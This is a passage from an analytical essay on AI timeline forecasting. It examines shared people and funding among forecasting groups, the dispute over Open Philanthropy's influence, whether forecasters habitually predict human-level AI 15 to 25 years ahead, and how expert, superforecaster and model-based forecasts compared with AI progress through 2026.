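The organizations that produce these forecasts also share people. Eli Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's update and is now one of the AI Futures Project's main forecasters. Misha Yagudin, another Samotsvety contributor, commented on Epoch AI's review. In that review, Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight among the judgments, more than any other forecast. Ege Erdil, who built one of the outside-view models in the review, later worked at Epoch AI. Cotra has moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, where a colleague published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Kokotajlo, who leads that project's forecasts with Lifland, suggested the deference survey in which he was one of the people named most often.

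Open Philanthropy is the main financial link. It commissioned the biological anchors report and Davidson's prior. Karnofsky, who based his own forecast on its research, disclosed that he was its co-CEO. It also paid for forecasts of AI progress organized by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, as he confirmed in a discussion of the funder's influence.

Overlaps like these give people many chances to hear one another's dates before publication, and a funder's opinion can matter to people who depend on its grants. These connections do not show that anyone changed a forecast as a result. Researchers also find mistakes by commenting on colleagues' drafts.

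### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025) made a more serious accusation that December in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had adopted timelines of around 30 years for bad reasons. He also thought these beliefs had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over better ones. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the views MIRI should address if it wanted a grant. If other applicants heard the same, they had a financial reason to accept her framework, so their agreement with it would be weak evidence. Yudkowsky asked anyone with contrary information to come forward.

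Several people replied that private opinions had varied much more. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years around 2017. His impression was that people around the organization generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did in her report.

In 2017 Toby Ord, another philosopher, asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, almost two decades before the median of Cotra's model three years later. But five of the eight fell between 2032 and 2035, and hiding the curves could not remove the influence of years of conversation between colleagues. Ord also published the figures eight years later, when early dates seemed more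 plausible.

An anonymous commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared publicity would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, which nobody can check, but it is consistent with MacAskill's account. If it is right, the published forecasts left out some of the earliest dates, so readers would have seen more agreement than existed even if no forecaster had copied another.

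A former researcher at a Berkeley center funded by Open Philanthropy accepted Yudkowsky's description of the funder's timeline in 2020 but disputed his account of how the organization influenced others. Someone from Open Philanthropy had once refused to give the researcher an opinion, to keep grantees from fitting their work to it. The researcher agreed that some communities deferred heavily to the organization, but thought its reputation for good thinking mattered more than its money. The researcher also said that Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

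Karnofsky also replied, saying that his published 2021 probabilities were close to what he had believed for several years, and that he now gave transformative AI a better than even chance by about 2031. He knew of very few people who had publicly made comparably specific forecasts that now looked more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with one. A reader in 2021 would therefore have had trouble learning from people who expected transformative AI sooner, whatever they believed in private.

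Yudkowsky suspected that even superforecasters had given answers that would please the funder, Open Philanthropy. Another commenter objected that forecasters trying to please it would have predicted faster progress, but these had forecast far less spending on training runs than Cotra had. Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy had quietly signaled that it preferred disagreement toward later dates. He pointed to its contest for criticisms of its views, where he said all the prizes had gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. The commenter replied that it was equally plausible that Open Philanthropy wanted forecasters to be more extreme, so that its own views looked moderate.

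The commenter has the better argument. If both agreement and disagreement with a funder count as signs of its influence, the forecasts can't test whether that influence exists. Dated records are more useful. Davidson's later model, which pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's, appeared two months after ChatGPT. A cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines were respectable, but an engineer who worked on the model said that a spreadsheet with its basic argument existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out.

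Some people disagreed that Cotra's date was bad. Matthew Barnett pointed out that she had defined transformative AI as software able to raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. He considered a median of around 2050 still reasonable by that definition, and his own was 2045. Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports as sincere attempts to open the reasoning to criticism. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were sincere, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to hold beliefs about timelines "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends."

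### Disagreement inside the circle

Many forecasters in close contact disagree, which suggests that they aren't mostly copying one another's dates. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians decades apart in their 2023 dialogue. Samotsvety's eight forecasters met to discuss their predictions, and their medians still ranged from 2034 to 2060.

Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, and argued that everyone should derive a timeline from some version of her model instead of averaging it with other methods. Yet his own inputs to it gave a date two decades before hers. In general, the evidence that forecasters borrow models and inputs from one another is much stronger than the evidence that they borrow dates, but forecasters who borrow a model also borrow its flaws.

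Some forecasters also try to prevent cascades. One who gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years said the probabilities they publish are usually close to what they believed before deferring to others. After deferring, they would give a somewhat wider range and a later median. They added that the two views are hard to separate completely, because even their own reasoning draws on conversations with many people.

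The people in these examples have spent a great deal of time on the subject. People who haven't can hardly avoid deferring to others, so copying is probably more common among those who repeat timelines than among those who build them. The number of people who give the same date is therefore a poor measure of the evidence for it.

Karnofsky granted in 2021 that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but he argued against waiting for a mature field of experts to reach a consensus, because transformative AI might arrive first. He also argued that taking the idea seriously in public would attract better criticism, and that anyone who ignores every claim without expert consensus will never be among the first to notice an important one. Open Philanthropy had already sent several of its reports to outside reviewers, including machine learning researchers for biological anchors and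 economists for a report on explosive growth. Some reviewers had significant disagreements with the reports.

His point about criticism has held up fairly well. Outsiders found the faulty growth rate in Cotra's model, but this took about five years, and the outside review had not prevented the error. His other two reasons are about when to act. A government can sensibly prepare for a date that only one careful group has proposed, but high stakes don't make several forecasts from that group independent evidence.

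## Has human-level AI always been predicted 15 to 25 years ahead?

Two forecasters who have never met and use different data and methods could still give the same date if people tend to place human-level AI about 20 years away whatever the evidence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* mentions such a tendency, with predictions clustering around "in 25 years or so" no matter when anyone asks. Agreement that came from this habit would provide no evidence about AI, and checking whether the forecasters had read each other's work wouldn't reveal it. But the habit would show up in forecasts made at different times, because the predicted date would move a year later with every year that passed.

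### The 95 predictions

Most of the evidence that people habitually predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper draws on a literature search by two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), who found 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the source gave a range, he used the midpoint. If it gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year, and if it was a survey, he used the median expert's answer. Some people had predicted only when a weaker AI or a superintelligence would arrive, and he used those dates unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or a deadline.

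The predicted arrival years varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between experts were common. The waits, from the time of the prediction to the predicted arrival, were more alike. Of 62 predictions labeled "expert," 21 (34%) had waits of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waits followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

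Even in Armstrong and Sotala's data, almost two-thirds of the 95 predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range, so "always" is a large exaggeration. Some of the 34 predictions inside the range would be expected even if forecasters didn't favor it. For illustration, if the predicted waits were spread smoothly around a median of 22 years, with about two-thirds of them between 10 and 49 years, about 23 of the 95 would fall in the range. The actual count is noticeably higher.

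### What the corrections changed

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping them by the person's field.

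| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But a habit common to all people should have appeared in that group too, although it was too small to show much. The recount also used a wider range of waits. It found 36% of predictions in a 15-year span, the same share that the original data had in a 10-year span, so the clustering looks weaker after the correction. (The recount also read some of the dates differently.)

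AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a broader cleanup, which removed duplicates, survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (five), a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Only three of the 65 were made between 1971 and 1992. The data are therefore weak evidence of what people in general have predicted since the 1950s, and the futurists could have picked up similar dates from one another.

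The argument about failed predictions also has a flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an example like this one. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters split evenly between waits of 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the 1980 predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of those from 1990 and a third of those from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions are. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the full set. If they don't, the later predictions must include fewer long waits than the earlier ones, which is evidence that the pattern has changed.

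Comparing earlier and later predictions gives the idea of a fixed wait more support. AI Impacts found similar waits before and after 2000, and a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its wait. If everyone had kept expecting the same arrival date, waits would have shrunk by a year every year and the correlation would have been strongly negative. But most of the predictions were made within about 20 years of each other, which is too short a period to show a long-term trend.

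It can also be reasonable for the predicted wait to stay the same. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing that changes this figure, will always have a median forecast 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the same general point, that some sensible probability distributions look the same after time has passed.

### Safe dates and life-saving dates

One proposed reason for choosing about 20 years is that it suits the predictor's career. The event is close enough to make the work seem important, but nobody can show that the prediction was wrong until the predictor is near retirement. AI Impacts considers the evidence for this motive weak, though it found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. This gap could arise because people choose exciting dates when speaking in public, or because people who already expect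 AI soon are more likely to speak up.

The other explanation is the Maes–Garreau law, named by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. It holds that people predict an exciting technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea came from Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. Every predicted date reportedly matched the predictor's seventieth birthday. Nobody kept the data, and Kelly heard the story secondhand.

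The law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the law held, a 30-year-old would typically predict a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old about 20, so age and waiting time would be strongly negatively correlated. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017). AI Impacts suggests the law might still hold for uploading, which could save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would.

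### What early surveys found

Surveys are a better test of a general habit because they include people who would never have published a date. The earliest is a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number who chose each wait for AI at an adult human level. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom printed nearly the same numbers as percentages, but theirs add up to only 62.)

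The poll had no option between 20 and 50 years, so people who expected AI in 35 years had to round. Nearly everyone who expected it in 15 to 25 years would have chosen 20, but only a quarter of respondents did. The median answer was 50 years. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) noted that this was longer than the median in almost all later surveys and concluded that researchers had not simply kept saying "twenty years."

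Other early surveys, most of which *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists, also tended to give waits longer than 25 years.

| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | after 2056, or never | more than 50 |
| AGI conference, 2009 (passing a Turing test) | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
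| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 | 2035 | about 24 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |

At AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organizers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, only three chose 11 to 25 years. Fifty chose more than 50 years, and another 50 chose "never."

Müller and Bostrom got 170 replies from four groups with very different views of AI. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2048 among people at a philosophy conference where many doubted that AI would advance quickly, and 2040 among people at a conference on building AGI. It was 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for the field's most-cited authors. Individuals disagreed widely, even though the closeness of these medians looks like corroboration. Within each group, the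 standard deviation of the dates was between 110 and 200 years, inflated by a few people who gave very distant ones.

### How extreme was the early hype?

The early public predictions were more optimistic than the surveys. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the overall median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The mathematician I. J. Good is the clearest example of a forecaster whose date moved. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1962 he gave 1978 for a machine that could set off an explosion in scientific progress. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994. These predictions were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, all within the 15-to-25-year range.

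But Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate the hype of 1956 to 1973. The best-known quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article was unreliable in other ways too. For example, it called Alan Turing "Ronald."

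Muehlhauser also gives the context of Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough surroundings or face to face with customers, so he was not predicting that machines would replace everyone. His forecast and I. J. Good's were still far too early, since no machine could do every human job in 1980.

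For nearly two decades after about 1973, few experts publicly discussed human-level AI as something they might see within a few decades. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder, said it would take "five to 500 years." According to Muehlhauser, the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about programs for narrow commercial tasks.

### Are recent dates moving with the calendar?

If forecasters always predict human-level AI the same number of years ahead, their predicted dates should move one year later each year, whereas if they keep to a fixed date, the wait should shrink by one year each year. If the wait shrinks faster than that, forecasters can't be using a fixed wait.

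| Forecast | When | 50% date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Biological anchors | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
| LEAP superforecasters, on the same condition | April–May 2026 | 2047 | 21 |
| Metaculus, AGI | February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
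| Metaculus, weakly general AI | second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | about 1 |

The forecasts from 2012 and 2020 both put human-level AI about 30 years away. A habit of saying "about 30 years" could explain this, but Armstrong and Sotala described a different habit. The theory that forecasters habitually predict a fixed wait explains very little if its proponents can choose the length of the wait after seeing the forecasts.

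By 2026 many predicted waits were much shorter. The targets in the table differ, so the best evidence comes from sources that repeated a question. The Decoder reported that the early Metaculus date for weakly general AI was 2050. The wait on that question fell from 30 years to about one in less than seven years. The drop is smaller if measured from August 2020, when the date had briefly fallen to about 2032, but the wait still shrank by about 11 years in six. In the large researcher survey, the wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. Cotra's wait fell from 30 years in 2020 to 18 in 2022.

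A fixed wait can't explain any of these changes, though a change of mood or forecasters copying one another still could. New evidence is at least a plausible cause. In April, the AI Futures Project cited new measurements of AI models when it moved its dates earlier. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, which would give them a good reason to shorten their timelines. The career motive doesn't fit the earliest dates either, because events could prove Lifland and colleagues wrong in little more than a year.

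It is harder to rule out this pattern in the LEAP panel's forecasts. Its experts predicted a wait of 24 years and its superforecasters 21, both within the 15-to-25-year range. The experts' figure is only about three years shorter than the one Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave more than a decade earlier. However, LEAP's definition of AGI is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which only required AI to do most jobs as well as a typical person. The experts' predicted wait also rises to more than 30 years, outside the range, without the condition that AGI comes before 2100. One round of answers can't show whether the panel's predicted wait stays the same over time, but asking the same question in a few years could.

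A predicted date can also keep moving back when it is only a few years away. At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about two years, and they still expected it in about two years in July 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. The passage of time alone can explain some of that, but forecasters may also have got used to thinking of AGI as two years away. The forecast later fell to about one year, which counts against a fixed habit, but that is only one change.

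## Which way has each method erred so far?

In spring 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of January 2026 for weakly general AI. That was too early, since the question was still open months later. Forecasts from several other methods have tended to be too late.

The direction of these errors affects what agreement shows. Suppose two methods both give 2045 for AGI. If the first usually gives dates that are too late, AGI will probably arrive by 2045, and if the second usually gives dates that are too early, it probably won't arrive much before then. Together they place the true date close to 2045. But if both methods usually give dates that are too late, their agreement supports 2045 only as an upper limit, and AGI could easily arrive in 2030.

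Nobody can correct for these biases, because nobody knows how large they are. AGI has not arrived and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, there are no resolved forecasts to learn from. The best available evidence comes from forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark scores and company revenue.

### What forecasters missed in 2022

The 169 superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 questions that now have answers. AI systems did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

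| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' answers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But progress in language models drove all of them, so one success made the others more likely. If the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely of the four. The results are therefore better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate mistakes.

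The same superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

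Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. However, neither the individuals nor the medians beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Correlated errors would produce this result, since averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes. But the rule also had an advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

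Like the superforecasters, the tournament's experts underestimated how fast spending on training runs would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected growth of 5.7% to 19.5% a year, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91.4%. Both groups started from the same figure for current spending, $60 million, so the experts' forecast was low because of the growth rate they chose.

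### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A more bullish group forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
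| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering. Anyone who had seen that result had a much smaller rise left to predict.

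Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The outdated starting figure in the survey explains little of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still $11 billion too low. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

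The LEAP panel's experts were further off on coding. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score came from solving five of only 15 problems, so it is weak evidence that five years of expected progress happened in a few weeks. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one.

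Time horizons are a clearer example because LEAP asked three groups the same question. On 20 April 2026, the longest task that an AI model could complete with 80% reliability was about 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

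The panel's medians are about what METR's original trend would have predicted, though the panelists may not have done that calculation. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as in that trend, 1.5 hours grows to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every four months, the rate Kokotajlo was using that April, it reaches about 6.4 hours.

Todd describes a similar mistake in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then became more accurate.

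In Todd's October 2026 scoring of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too fast. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The ranking doesn't hold for every question. When LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, superforecasters gave an earlier date (2028) than experts did (2030). Todd had also taken part in the debate he was scoring, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility.

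The largest miss Todd reports is in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

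Errors in older forecasts were more balanced. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 researcher survey's predictions for 32 milestones and concluded that, overall, researchers had been about right. Open Philanthropy analyzed 69 Metaculus questions about AI that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so their errors did not lean either way overall. Some of the computing questions concerned general supercomputers, which have little to do with AI. Most of the 69 questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress therefore comes mostly from the years since 2022.

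### Was *AI 2027* too fast?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many predictions that people can now check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in their scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 24 months after publication would happen after 32 months.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. They also thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start.

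Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how such results are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that improvement may come from a change in method, because the update excluded older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also counted several events in the scenario's account of mid-2026 as misses. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and leading American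 companies had not secured themselves against skilled criminals and disloyal employees.

Even this scenario was too slow in one respect. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research is about five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is right. That contribution drives the scenario's later events, so it matters more than a benchmark score from 2025. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, while the shortfall on SWE-bench is a measured result.

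Progress slower than in *AI 2027* also doesn't show that its authors' median forecasts were too early. The scenario describes the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Someone can consider 2027 the most likely single year for AGI and still think AGI is more likely than not to come later.

### Do these errors carry over to transformative AI?

Forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about transformative AI. If high scores mean less for ordinary work than people assume, AI could pass every test early but still take a long time to transform the economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. It's easier to be right about something that hasn't changed, but GDP and employment are closer to the definition of transformative AI than a mathematics score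 is. Revenue suggests that forecasts were too conservative, since customers were paying for AI much sooner than even bullish forecasters expected.

How much an error should change a forecaster's AGI date depends on how they reached that date. If someone extrapolated a seven-month doubling time and it turns out to be 3.6 months, their forecast wait should be about half as long. A forecaster who expected fast progress on benchmarks but doubted it would lead to AGI has no reason to change the date.

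Accuracy on near-term questions has not shown whose long-range views to trust either. In the XPT, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. But 90% of the respondents expected it by 2040, so the survey can't show whether people with much longer timelines would have done worse.

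Revisions to a forecast can also suggest which way it erred. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The researcher survey's date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier twice, and so has Cotra's median. These moves suggest that the original dates were too late, though one large surprise could have caused them all. Kokotajlo has revised in both directions. Sarma and colleagues record that he moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that he had moved it earlier.

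| Method | Likely direction of error | Probable cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Late | Respondents expect an older, slower trend to continue | Moderate: large misses since 2022, but the 2016 milestones were about right |
| Biological anchors | Late | The growth rate for algorithms was too low | Strong for that input, but nobody can yet check the compute requirement |
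| Benchmark and usage trends | Late for scores and revenue, possibly early for transformative AI | Growth sped up, but the tests favor tasks that are easy to check | Good for scores and revenue, weak for transformative AI |
| Prediction platforms | Mixed | Users underestimated benchmarks, then moved their dates much earlier after ChatGPT | Weak: one median date for weakly general AI has passed |
| Outside-view priors | Late | They ignore progress that falls short of AGI | Very weak: they make no near-term predictions that anyone can score |

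Forecasts based on how much AI helps workers could also be too early if they rely on workers' own estimates. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

The researcher survey and biological anchors, which agreed most closely in 2021, both probably erred late. Their agreement was therefore better evidence that transformative AI would arrive by the 2050s than that it would arrive during that decade. Expert panels and benchmark trends might err in opposite directions, so a match between them would be more informative. But in 2026 their dates were more than 20 years apart, so knowing that the true date lies between them would rule out almost none of the period that planners are arguing about.

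### Did everyone make the same mistake?

When several groups miss one outcome in the same direction, the cause may be an event that nobody had good reason to expect. Correlated error is easier to recognize when the same mistake recurs. Benchmarks provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests, because a model that does well on one usually does well on others. But researchers had already seen the rapid progress of 2022 and 2023 when they answered the 2024 survey, and LEAP's experts had seen still more before they underestimated coding scores in 2025, so a single surprise in 2022 can't explain those later misses.

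The pattern is not universal, and it depends partly on who answers. AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark results well, but they had chosen to take part and mostly expected human-level AI soon. Such people will look accurate when progress is fast, whether or not they are better forecasters. AI Digest's respondents were also forecasting only one year ahead, compared with about three for XPT participants. Company leaders have the advantage of seeing models before release, but they are biased toward optimistic predictions because these help them raise money.

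Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which could correlate their errors. Shared networks and incentives can't fully explain LEAP's forecasts of time horizons. The medians from experts, superforecasters and the public were within half an hour of one another, and most members of the public don't belong to those networks or have those incentives. All three medians were probably too low, since by October Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. The more likely reason is that all three groups expected the slower trend to continue, which they could have done without influencing one another.
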